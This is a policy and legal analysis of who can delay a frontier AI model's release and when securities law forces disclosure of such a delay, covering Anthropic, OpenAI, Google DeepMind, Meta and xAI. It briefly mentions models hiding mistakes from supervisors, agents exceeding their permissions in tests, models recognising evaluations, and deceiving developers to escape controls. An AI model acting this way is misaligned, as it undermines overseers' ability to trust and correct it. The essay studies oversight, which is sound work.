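OpenAI needed two state attorneys general to accept the change, because they supervise charities. The company is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California. Kathy Jennings of Delaware set out her terms in a *Statement of No Objection* (2025), and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with Rob Bonta of California.

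The terms allow the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the foundation, to require safeguards, including a halt to a release, even if the model is within the risk thresholds that would otherwise allow it. The committee's chair must sit on the foundation's board and not on the company's, but can attend the company's board meetings and receives the information the company's directors get. OpenAI also had a year to ensure that at least two of the foundation's directors, including the chair, were not directors of the company.

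Another term requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security questions, not the financial interests of shareholders. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In principle, a director can't vote against a safety delay on the grounds that it would cost $2 billion. But a director could argue that the mission needs the revenue, and it would be hard to prove that this was an excuse.

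Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the committee can also review leadership's decision on a release and demand reports, and the board can reverse that decision. The December 2023 version had a simpler rule, which allowed OpenAI to deploy a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. The 2025 version instead requires that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, which leaves more to judgment.

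After the Hugging Face break-in, Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules. Over the following weeks, the company announced measures that included the training pauses and the limits on who could use GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities. The committee has a well-documented power to halt a release, but there isn't good evidence of whether it is willing to use it. OpenAI's public accounts don't establish whether the committee asked for any of these measures, or whether managers acted first and told the committee later.

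### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, so it has no outside shareholders or independent board of its own. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. When a model reaches an early warning level, the company draws up a response plan and submits it for approval to internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council. The members of these bodies are Google employees, and Alphabet's chief executive ranks above all of them. Google's founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each.

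Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) requires the company to stop developing a model that reaches the "critical" risk threshold until it can reduce the danger, and bars it from releasing a model that reaches the "high" threshold. Senior managers make these decisions. Mark Zuckerberg runs the company, chairs its board and holds about 61 percent of the shareholder votes. The other directors could vote to dismiss him, but he could then use his shareholder votes to replace them.

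xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) assigns categories of risk to employees whom it calls risk owners. The company was once a benefit corporation in Nevada but had given up that status by May 2024, CNBC reported the following year. It now belongs to SpaceX, whose listing concentrated power with Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

| Company | Who can stop a release | Who has to hear of the finding | Who can overrule a request to stop | Who can remove that person |
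| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board; the trust, if the case relies on marginal risk | Board and trust, after managers approve a Risk Report | Chief executive, with the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, most of which the trust elects |
| OpenAI | Leadership; the Safety and Security Committee | Safety Advisory Group and leadership, then the committee | Leadership, unless the committee or the board reverses it | The company's board, which the foundation appoints |
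| Google DeepMind | Google's managers and internal councils | The internal councils | Alphabet's chief executive | Alphabet's board; Page and Brin can outvote other shareholders in electing it |
| Meta | Senior managers | Internal reviewers and senior managers | Zuckerberg | The board on paper; in practice nobody without Zuckerberg's consent |
| xAI | Managers | Risk owners | Musk | SpaceX's board on paper; in practice probably nobody without Musk's consent |

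Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules that let a body outside management block a release. The boards of the other three parent companies could order a delay, as any board can, but at Meta and SpaceX they would be ordering the man who controls their seats. Alphabet is a little different because the founders who control its board seats aren't its chief executive, so a dispute could reach people who hadn't made the original decision.

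### What the benefit-corporation statute adds

Delaware's law on public benefit corporations requires directors to balance shareholders' interests against those of affected people and the company's public purpose, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give each. A board could therefore meet this requirement whether it delayed a model for three months or released it on time.

The law also protects directors who make such a choice. Under section 365 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, they meet their duties to the company and its shareholders if the decision is informed, they have no conflicting personal interest, and at least some people of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. Owning shares doesn't by itself count as a conflict. An investor who challenged a board for giving up revenue for safety would have to show that the delay was close to irrational, and a board that says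 no to its safety team gets the same protection.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to the public on account of its interest in the stated benefit, so people harmed by a model can't sue under this law, though they might have other claims. According to *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic created the trust partly because the legal form allows directors to consider the public but doesn't make them accountable to it.

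Shareholders who sue must own at least 2 percent of the company or, if it is listed, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million bought about 24,100 shares. A pension fund or a wealthy individual could easily hold that many. They would then have to overcome the protection for directors, which is harder.

The company must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. The report must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, and an assessment of whether the company met those objectives. Anthropic (2026) plans to publish its report annually, and the first edition closes with commentary from the trust. A company could use the report to explain what it held back and why, but the statute doesn't require the report to list individual delays.

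Enforcing Anthropic's trust agreement is much harder than suing under the statute. According to Sharma, an outside investor or group must hold at least 10 percent of the votes attached to "Non-Trust Voting Shares" for a continuous year and throughout the lawsuit. The calculation excludes the founders' special share and any shares that trustees own. Judging by the founders' reported percentages, Anthropic has roughly 7.5 billion Class A shares, so 10 percent would be about 750 million shares, worth around $62 billion at the offering price.

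Very few investors could assemble enough qualifying shares. Amazon and Google have the money, but their Class N shares carry no general vote and so presumably don't count. If managers ignored the trust's rights, the realistic plaintiffs would be the trustees, the company or Founder LLC. The trustees would have good reason to sue, but the other two might be the defendants. OpenAI's arrangement is stronger here because two public officials who own no shares in the company can hold it to the terms they negotiated.

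### A request for 90 days

Suppose a new model is due out in ten days. The safety team finds that the model sometimes hides its mistakes from the people supervising it, and asks for 90 days to fix this. The chief executive thinks the problem is minor and refuses.

At Anthropic, the team would go first to the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include approving releases. The officer and the chief executive decide together, and the policy doesn't specify who prevails if they disagree. The chief executive could presumably replace the officer, but that would be awkward if the officer were a founder, because each founder has one of the seven votes in Founder LLC. Kaplan, who took the post in 2024, was a founder.

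If the officer sides with the chief executive, staff could report a breach of the policy, but there may not have been one, since the policy lets these two people decide. If an investigation confirmed a breach that involved a material safety risk, managers would have to notify the board promptly. Otherwise the board might not hear about the complaint until the next quarterly update, by which time the model might have been on sale for almost three months.

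So somebody needs to call a director such as Narasimhan or Liddell, who could ask for an urgent board meeting. The board could order the delay or even dismiss the chief executive. If the board backed him, the trust could replace the directors it elects. The trust could also ask for an outside review. Anthropic would have a week to send the reviewers its Risk Report and would ask for their comments within another 30 days. The review would fit into a 90-day delay but not into the ten days left before launch, and asking for one doesn't stop the release.

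The outcome changes if the chief executive needs a Risk Report to proceed and the report relies heavily on pointing to a rival's model to defend the company's own. The board and the trust would then each have a veto, and the team would need to convince only one of them to use it.

The route at OpenAI is shorter. If the team takes its finding to the Safety Advisory Group and leadership rejects the group's recommendation to wait, the Safety and Security Committee can halt the release itself. It can do this without dismissing anyone, even if the model meets the framework's thresholds. Altman could ask the foundation's board to overrule the committee or change its members, but other directors would have to agree. OpenAI has also promised the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

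The committee has to find out within the ten days, however, and a short or late briefing from leadership could leave out the disagreement. The staff who might go around their managers have seen three colleagues lose their jobs in disputed circumstances. So at both companies, the safety team probably gets its delay if it reaches a determined outsider before launch, and not otherwise. OpenAI gives that outsider a better way to delay a launch, while Anthropic's trustees are further removed from the company's business.

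A third possibility, which neither structure is meant to prevent, is that everyone follows the rules and the chief executive still gets his way because the directors hear both sides and agree with him.

### Does insulation from shareholders protect safety?

Founders and trustees who can't lose a shareholder vote are free to make decisions that hurt the share price. Anthropic warns investors in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term. An activist fund that wanted Fable's safeguards loosened to increase sales could not vote out the founders or the trust's directors. The delay of the next training run is some evidence that this freedom is real, since Anthropic disclosed the delay while asking the public for nearly $80 billion.

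But the same freedom protects founders who choose speed. Meta is the clearest example. Shareholder activists who wanted more caution than management did tried for years to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, but the company resisted them, and they couldn't outvote Zuckerberg's shares. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle the matter, The Straits Times reports.

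Anthropic's founders could choose speed too. As thezvi reads the prospectus, the core business plan is to have AI systems speed up the development of their successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic said after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place". Someone who sincerely believes this could refuse the 90 days for what they see as safety reasons.

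Voting control also doesn't protect founders from all commercial pressure. Each of Anthropic's seven founders has around 240 million shares, including options, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. A 10 percent fall would cost each of them $2 billion on paper. They have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity, which weakens their personal motive to protect the share price but not the wish to have more to give away. Competitors, suppliers and staff also push for fast releases, even though they can't vote. OpenAI's directors didn't answer to shareholders in 2023, but they reversed themselves within days when employees threatened to leave.

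Insulation therefore seems to protect whatever the people in control already want. It helps safety when those people are cautious and when someone independent can remove them if they stop being cautious. Anthropic does better than Meta or SpaceX on the second condition, because the trust elects most of the board and controlling the other votes requires four founders to agree. But those four would come from a close-knit group that has stayed together since founding the company five years ago. And if thezvi is right about the employees' votes, the trust's check is weakest when the founders and staff both want to go faster.

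### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump described it as morally binding, but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

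The committee would change least at OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have one. It isn't clear whether the accord had anything to do with Anthropic's. At Meta and xAI, a committee could at least ensure that some outside directors heard about a finding before launch. But it couldn't make a delay hold against a founder who controls the votes, unless he agreed in advance to be bound by it.

The auditor could matter more, depending on what it has to check. Anthropic's annual third-party review checks whether the company followed its own procedures. In the example above, such a reviewer would probably find nothing wrong, because the policy allowed the chief executive to refuse. An auditor who could also report that the safety team had asked for 90 days, and why, would give directors information they can't reliably get from managers.

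Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he knows how regulators make companies accept outside auditors. The SEC had statutory power to do this, but under the accord he has to rely on persuasion. The public accounts discussed here don't name an external auditor at any of the six companies, or specify who would choose one and who would read its report.

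## When investors must be told

Directors can ask for test results and vote on a release, but investors mostly rely on what the company publishes. American securities law doesn't entitle investors to every important fact. A developer has to disclose a safety delay only if the delay is material, meaning a reasonable investor would consider it important, and a separate obligation applies. That obligation can come from a form the company must file or from its earlier statements to investors.

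### When a delay is material

Under the U.S. Supreme Court's test, a fact counts as material when there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would matter to a reasonable shareholder who was deciding how to vote. The fact need not change anyone's vote, but it must significantly alter the "total mix" of available information. The Court set this test in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a case about a 1969 takeover. National Industries had bought 34 percent of TSC, and the two companies then asked TSC's shareholders to approve a sale of its assets to National. A shareholder complained that the document describing the deal left out facts about National's influence. A lower court treated as material any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court rejected this as too broad, because managers who feared lawsuits would overwhelm shareholders with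 trivial information.

TSC's shareholders already knew about National's stake and its five nominees on a board of ten. The Court therefore wouldn't rule without a trial that two nominees' senior posts on the board were also material. By the same reasoning, if a developer has announced a delay on its blog, leaving it out of the next quarterly report changes the total mix of information less. The omission could still matter if the blog post didn't mention the cost.

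A delay that may never happen is harder to judge. Basic Incorporated, a supplier to the steel industry, publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was negotiating a merger, then agreed to one in December 1978. Shareholders who had sold their stock before the agreement sued. In *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on how likely it is and how much it would affect the company. Merger talks can be material even when they will probably fail, since a merger may end a small company's separate existence.

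Suppose Anthropic's testers find a fault in a nearly finished model, and managers see a 20 percent chance that fixing it will take three months. At the $3.75 billion estimated earlier for a delay of that length, the expected loss is

0.20 × $3.75 billion = $750 million.

That is about 4.4 percent of the $16.96 billion in revenue that Anthropic reported for the third quarter. If managers decide to delay, the expected loss rises to the full $3.75 billion, or 22 percent of that revenue, so the decision is much more likely to be material than the original finding. At Alphabet, which takes in more than $100 billion a quarter, even the full $3.75 billion loss would be less than 4 percent of quarterly revenue.

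This multiplication is only a rough guide, because the Court wanted judges to look at all the facts. It suggested judging the likelihood of a merger from board resolutions, instructions to bankers and negotiations. For a delay, the equivalent evidence might be a safety group's recommendation to wait, a new date in the internal launch plan, or a decision to use the model's chips for something else.

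The $750 million falls just under 5 percent, a threshold that some companies and auditors use as a rule of thumb. The SEC staff's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) accepts it as a first step but warns against relying on it alone. A smaller error can matter if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a change in a trend, or affects whether a company meets the terms of its loans. Anthropic is close enough to breaking even that $750 million could decide whether a quarter ended in profit, and missing its revenue conditions could raise the interest on its Broadcom notes. The bulletin is about errors in financial statements and isn't a binding rule, but it uses the courts' definition of materiality.

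A safety finding can also be material before testers have enough data to be sure of it. In the 2011 Matrixx case, a drug manufacturer argued that reports of harm to users didn't matter to investors unless they showed a statistically significant risk. The Supreme Court rejected that rule, as the law firm Proskauer explains. A developer therefore can't assume that a finding is immaterial because an agent exceeded its permissions in only one of fifty test runs. Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question about misbehaving models is whether AI companies can scale.

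### Silence and half-truths

A company can lawfully keep quiet about some material facts. Macquarie Infrastructure owned terminals that stored a high-sulfur fuel oil, and a United Nations agency adopted a sulfur limit that threatened demand for the oil. The company didn't discuss the limit in its public offering documents. When it later announced a drop in storage contracts, its share price fell about 41 percent, and an investor sued under one part of Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously that "pure omissions" don't violate that part of the rule.

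The rule does cover half-truths, which are accurate statements that mislead because of what they leave out. The Court compared a child who doesn't mention eating a whole cake with one who admits only to having had dessert. A listed developer that never discusses its release schedule doesn't commit fraud just by postponing a model without announcing it. But if its chief executive tells analysts that the model is "moving through testing" after deciding to hold it back, that is probably a half-truth.

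Several filing requirements can oblige a company to disclose a delay. The SEC's Regulation S-K, its main list of required disclosures outside the financial statements, covers risk factors and, where material, the status of work on new products. Item 303 of the regulation also requires companies to describe known trends or uncertainties that are "reasonably likely" to have a material effect on revenue or income. The SEC treats "reasonably likely" as a lower bar than "more likely than not" but a higher one than "remote". Managers could therefore argue either way about whether a 20 percent chance of delay meets that standard, but once they have decided to delay, only the size of the effect is uncertain.

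After Macquarie, investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a missing Item 303 disclosure unless the omission made another statement misleading. The SEC can still enforce Item 303. Nasdaq also requires its listed companies to announce material information promptly except in unusual circumstances, which could oblige Anthropic to disclose a delay before its next quarterly report. But investors generally can't sue a company for breaking an exchange's rules.

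### A company that says it "may" delay

Suppose a listed developer decides on 1 April to hold a model back for three months. On 10 May it files a quarterly report containing the sentence "We may delay new models for safety reasons, which could reduce our revenue." The sentence is literally true, but a reader would probably conclude that no delay was under way.

Two rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, suggest that this could be a half-truth. In 2018 Google discovered that a software bug had exposed private data from its social network, Google+. Google's lawyers warned executives that disclosure would attract regulators. Alphabet told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors hadn't materially changed. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the court allowed investors to sue over those reports, even though engineers had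 already fixed the bug. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

The other ruling concerned Facebook, now Meta. Its annual report for 2016 warned that outsiders could misuse people's data, although the company already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. Facebook argued that the misuse hadn't yet harmed its business, but a divided court held in *In re Facebook* (2023) that presenting the misuse as hypothetical could still mislead investors. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in November 2024 without resolving the question. Both Ninth Circuit rulings let the lawsuits continue without deciding whether the companies were liable.

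Some courts are more forgiving. In a 2015 case about the restaurant company Yum! Brands, the Sixth Circuit reasoned that readers understand risk factors as warnings about the future. This reasoning is partly persuasive, since listing every past problem would produce the trivia that the Supreme Court feared in TSC. But a company could avoid misleading investors with one sentence, such as "We have delayed one model by about three months and may delay others." Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft all have their headquarters in the Ninth Circuit's territory, so the stricter approach is safer for them. SpaceX is based in Texas, under a different appeals court.

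If the developer had filed its report in March and decided on the delay in April, "may" would have been accurate when written. Companies usually don't have to correct a statement just because later events have made it outdated, though Nasdaq's rule might still require an announcement. If managers were still undecided on 10 May, "may" would be defensible, but less so if the safety group had already recommended waiting.

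To win a fraud case, investors must also show that the defendants meant to mislead them or were reckless, so a finance chief who signs the report without knowing of the delay may have a good defence. In the Alphabet case, the lawyers' warning helped investors argue that senior executives knew about the bug. A developer can reduce the risk of such a case by having its safety team confirm the status of each major model before every filing.

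### Prospectuses, reports and private rounds

The same sentence can create different liability depending on where it appears.

| Where investors read it | Can they sue over silence alone? | Must they prove intent or recklessness? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prospectus | Yes, if a rule required the company to include the fact | No |
| Annual or quarterly report | Generally no | Yes, for fraud under Rule 10b-5 |
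| Documents for a private funding round | Generally no, unless the contract promised disclosure | Yes for fraud; usually no for breach of contract |

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 holds prospectuses to the strictest standard. It covers falsehoods, half-truths and omissions of required facts, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in Macquarie. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company can't. Federal law protects some forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, but not those made in a company's first public offering.

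Investors suing under Section 11 generally have to show that the document was misleading when the registration took effect, which for Anthropic was 18 November. Twelve days later, Amodei announced the hold on general release of new advanced models. The date Anthropic decided on the hold isn't public. If it decided after the registration took effect, the prospectus couldn't have mentioned the hold. If it decided earlier, investors could ask whether the hold was material and whether the prospectus gave them a fair picture.

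Rule 10b-5 also applies to private share sales, but the investors have a harder case to prove. In Basic, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed judges to presume that people who trade on an open market rely on the share price, and therefore on the public statements that affect it. An investor in a private round has no such market price and must normally show that they relied on a particular statement. It may help the investor if the company promised in the contract that nothing material had gone wrong since the last accounts, but an investor who agreed not to rely on anything outside the contract may have a weaker case.

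Under Regulation FD, a listed company can't privately give material information to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, or to analysts and fund managers, without also telling the public. If an executive accidentally reveals such information, the company has to publish it promptly, usually within about a day. The rule makes an exception for people who agree to keep the information confidential. Anthropic could therefore tell Amazon in confidence that a delayed model would change its need for chips, but its finance chief couldn't privately hint at this to a fund manager. The rule doesn't require a company to announce a delay that it has kept to itself.

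### What the SEC is changing

The SEC is trying to reduce how much companies have to disclose. In January 2026, its chairman, Paul Atkins, announced a full review of Regulation S-K, which contains the risk-factor and known-trend requirements (Mondaq, *SEC Chairman Announces Comprehensive Review Of Regulation S-K*). In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, he cited the warning in TSC about burying shareholders in trivia. He wants materiality, understood in financial terms, to be the only standard, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026). Under that approach, a company might not have to disclose a delay that revealed a serious danger but cost little.

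In May the SEC proposed letting companies replace their three quarterly reports with one half-year report. If a developer held back a model from April to June, a quarterly report in May would come during the delay, while a half-year report would probably appear only after the delay ended. The SEC has also proposed lighter requirements for every newly listed company for at least five years. A&O Shearman describes these as mainly relaxing rules on executive pay and audits, so they would have less effect on what investors hear about delays.

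Investors may also lose some ways to press for answers. In September 2025 the SEC said it would no longer hold up a share offering because the company requires investors to arbitrate securities claims. A year later it proposed to repeal Rule 14a-8, which lets shareholders put proposals, including requests for safety reports, on the ballot at annual meetings. A&O Shearman expects some final rules in early 2027, and the next administration could reverse them. None of the proposals A&O Shearman describes would repeal the ban on half-truths.

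### The case for mandatory disclosure

The argument that a listed developer must disclose a particular safety delay has three premises:

1. New releases drive the developer's revenue.
2. This delay is long enough to matter to a reasonable investor.
3. The company's existing statements would mislead investors if it didn't mention the delay.

If the first two premises are true, the delay is probably material. If the last premise is also true, the company has a duty to disclose it. A filing requirement such as Item 303 could also create that duty, even if the company had said nothing misleading.

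Anthropic's own statements make the first premise easy to defend. Besides linking its revenue to new models, it told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of launches is part of staying at the frontier, according to Axadle's *Anthropic Warns AI May Pose Existential Risks to Humanity in IPO Filing*. But overlapping launches also weaken the premise, because customers can buy one model while another is late. Anthropic's revenue also kept growing in its weak third quarter. The premise is weaker still at Alphabet or Microsoft, where most revenue comes from other products.

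Whether a delay is long enough to be material depends on the date investors expected. A company that has never announced a launch date can argue that six more weeks of testing is ordinary product development. Companies often miss internal dates, and a model released six weeks late may still beat its rivals. But even without an announced date, analysts often build a regular pace of releases into their forecasts. A six-week delay may still be immaterial if the developer has other new models to sell, but a three-month delay of its only major launch that year would be much harder to call immaterial.

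The last premise is the easiest to dispute, because it depends on the company's exact words. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors it regularly has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release. That statement doesn't promise a release date, so a later delay wouldn't make it false. But other statements could become misleading. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes a warning that new models might develop too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them in time. If a finished model were already waiting for safeguards, investors would need to know.

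Trade secrecy is a stronger argument against a duty to disclose a delay than against the delay being material. A rival that learned of the delay could use it to time its own launch, or infer that the developer's new training method had failed. The U.S. Supreme Court held in Basic that a company's wish for secrecy doesn't affect whether investors would consider a fact important, though it may affect whether the company has to speak yet. A developer can therefore keep a delay secret as long as nothing requires disclosure, but it can't use secrecy to excuse a misleading statement. If an analyst asks about the model, "we don't comment on release dates" is much safer than "everything is on schedule".

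Disclosure could also help attackers. If a company announces that its next model finds flaws in banking software, criminals and foreign governments have more reason to steal it. If the company says its protections against theft aren't ready, they may hurry. Companies therefore have a good reason to leave out technical details, which investors don't usually need. A developer could tell investors that it had postponed a major model by about three months while it improved security, and that it expected slower revenue growth. The SEC took a similar approach in its 2023 rule on cyberattacks, which requires companies to disclose serious attacks but not technical details that would hinder their response to the attack.

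In rare cases, merely disclosing that there is a delay may be dangerous, for example if everyone in the industry would guess which weakness had caused it. Securities law has no general exception for such cases. The company would need to speak to the SEC early and might have to postpone a share sale until it could disclose more.

The argument seems sound for any long delay of a major model at Anthropic during its offering. Nearly all of Anthropic's revenue comes from AI, it had told investors that launches matter, and Section 11 covers omitting required facts as well as telling half-truths. The argument is much weaker for a short delay at Alphabet that no executive has discussed publicly.

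### GPT-6.1 Astra and OpenAI's investors

OpenAI was reportedly raising money when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, shortly before the planned October release. OpenAI is private, so neither Regulation FD nor Nasdaq's rules applied. Investors also can't bring a Section 11 claim over its confidential draft prospectus, because it has never taken effect. They would mainly have to rely on Rule 10b-5 and their contracts.

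Suppose OpenAI had given prospective investors a plan with an October launch and a revenue forecast that depended on it. If the company then shelved the model and took the investors' money without correcting the plan, they would have a fairly strong claim that it had told them a half-truth. If the plan had no launch date and nobody had asked about the model, OpenAI could argue that it had simply stayed silent. An investor who had asked "are all your major releases on schedule?" would be in a much better position than one who hadn't.

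The strength of an investor's complaint would also depend on when they invested. Those with the best complaint would have committed money after OpenAI decided on the delay and before The Wall Street Journal reported it on 28 September, though it isn't public whether there were any such investors. Anyone who invested later could have read about the delay, but they might still have lacked important details, such as how often the model exceeded its permissions. By December, when OpenAI was reportedly meeting resistance as it tried to raise $20 billion, customers already had Astra 6.2.

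The cost of the delay alone may not have been material. At OpenAI's forecast growth rate, losing two months of growth would cost about $1 billion, just under 3 percent of the $35 billion in revenue it forecast for 2026. But the reason for the delay could matter more than the cost, because doubts about whether OpenAI's agents stay within their permissions could affect demand for more than one product.

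Insider-trading law can apply to private companies too, so an employee who knew that OpenAI had shelved a major model might have to tell the buyer before selling shares, or wait to sell. OpenAI could avoid much of the legal risk by giving buyers the same information or pausing employee share sales until the news was public.

There is no public evidence of what OpenAI told investors about the model, or when. Shelving it did not by itself break securities law. Whether OpenAI misled anyone depends on what it had said about the October release, in its documents and through its executives.

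### Reports under frontier AI laws

Frontier AI laws mostly require developers to report launches and incidents to the public or a government office, whether or not the developer is publicly traded.

| Law or code | Main events to report | Who receives the report | Does a delay alone require one? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Launch of a new frontier model | The public | No |
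| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents; regular summaries of risks from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, from January 2027 | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| EU code of practice | Planned launch in the EU; serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | No |

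SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, so withholding a model doesn't trigger the requirement. The developer must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The narrow definition of an incident includes a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk, but not every model that fails a safety test.

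California officials could learn more about a withheld model from the summaries about internal use. If a company stopped selling a model but its engineers kept using it, the state would receive a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment of that use. SB 53 exempts these summaries from public-records requests, so investors won't normally see them.

SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, or about how they manage those risks. This applies to OpenAI even though it isn't publicly traded. A developer could break this rule by blaming catastrophic risk for a delay caused by late chips, or by claiming its safeguards were ready when they weren't. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for companies of this size.

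New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The sources discussed here don't establish what SB 315 requires, so it can't count as evidence for or against a duty to report delays.

The EU code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, xAI has signed only its safety chapter, and Meta has refused. Signatories must send the AI Office a safety report before they release a covered model in the EU, and must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The AI Act separately requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed a set amount of training computation. European officials may therefore know that a model exists long before it goes on sale, but the developer doesn't have to tell them if the planned launch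 date changes.

These confidential reports could still matter in an investor lawsuit. Suppose a developer told California that a withheld model posed a serious risk, and in the same week told shareholders that its launches were on schedule. If a court ordered the company to hand over the report, it would be good evidence that the company knew what it told shareholders was misleading.

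## What developers have told investors

Securities law gives a company broad discretion over how it describes a safety delay, and often lets it say nothing. A company can warn that AI is dangerous, say that it might hold a model back, report that it has held one back, or estimate how much money the decision cost. Readers can easily confuse these disclosures. A prospectus with 90 pages of risks can seem frank even if investors can't learn from it which models are delayed.

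### Four kinds of statement

Suppose a developer has postponed a model by three months and expects to lose $2 billion in revenue as a result. It could truthfully tell investors any of the following.

| Kind of statement | What the developer might write | What an investor learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General warning | "Our models could cause serious harm." | The business carries a danger |
| Conditional statement | "We may delay models for safety reasons." | Managers claim the freedom to delay at shareholders' expense |
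| Report of a delay | "We have postponed one model by three months." | Forecasts may need changing, and there is a date to check later |
| Cost figure | "We expect this to reduce revenue by about $2 billion." | What this act of caution cost, for comparison with others |

An investor who read only the general warning and the conditional statement would have no reason to change a forecast. General warnings are also very hard to prove false, so a company risks little by making them. Reporting a delay is riskier because the company is claiming that a specific event happened.

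Leaving out the cost of a delay is less suspicious than leaving out the delay itself. To calculate the cost, the company has to estimate how fast it would have grown with the model on sale. That takes a lot of guesswork even with full access to the accounts, though the company could still give a range.

### Anthropic's general warnings

Anthropic's statements to investors about safety in its prospectus are mostly general warnings. The company wrote that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if developers are irresponsible, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). It also warned that an incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports.

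One of these warnings gives shareholders a financial reason to want delays. According to CBS News, Anthropic said the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Without that coverage, shareholders would bear much of the loss. An investor who cared only about money might therefore prefer to delay a dangerous model and lose three months of growth than risk a catastrophe, though Anthropic did not estimate either loss.

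Other warnings say that caution might not work. In the draft, Anthropic told investors that models may recognize when they are being tested, which "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", Wang and Soni report. Delaying models after bad test results protects a developer only if dangerous models fail the tests. Anthropic also said it might not correctly identify which capabilities it needs to restrict.

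If tests miss something before launch, the developer has to restrict the model later, which probably costs more. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, Anthropic warned that it might discover a model's capabilities only after launch and then have to withdraw, retrain or modify it "at significant expense". A government order had already taken Fable and Mythos offline once, in June. The warning is about capabilities discovered late, not government orders, so it doesn't present that suspension as something that has yet to happen.

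Anthropic warns that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Of its warnings, this is the hardest to reconcile with its promises, because a developer that always waited for its safeguards could avoid the problem, at least for the models it sells. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to do that, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence" that the systems are safe and will stay under human control. He added that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure.

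The warning is probably there because lawyers write risk factors to cover every bad outcome, including the company failing to keep its own promises, so investors shouldn't read it as a plan to release unsafe models. They also shouldn't treat a speech at the Nasdaq as a forecast of how long the next delay will last.

### "May delay" and the pace of releases

Anthropic is unusually direct in its prospectus, where it says its safety assessments may lead it to delay, restrict or withhold models. It also warns that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities even when this hurts near-term shareholder value, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

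In the September draft, Anthropic said its governance structure could produce decisions against investors' "short, medium or long-term financial interests", The Straits Times reported. Including long-term interests is more honest than mentioning only the "near-term", which suggests that patient shareholders will get their money back. If Anthropic held back a model for a year and a rival took its customers for good, shareholders might never recover the loss.

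These sentences are useful to managers as well as investors. Someone who bought shares after reading them will find it hard to complain that Anthropic never mentioned putting safety ahead of profit, which makes a later delay easier to defend. But because the sentences are conditional, they don't commit managers to delay anything, and managers could publish them for ten years without ever doing so.

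By contrast, Anthropic has said that a continuous, overlapping series of releases is "inherent" to staying at the frontier. Delaying one model while others go on sale would be consistent with that statement, but a six-month pause on all new models would break the series. Nothing in these statements prepares investors for such a pause.

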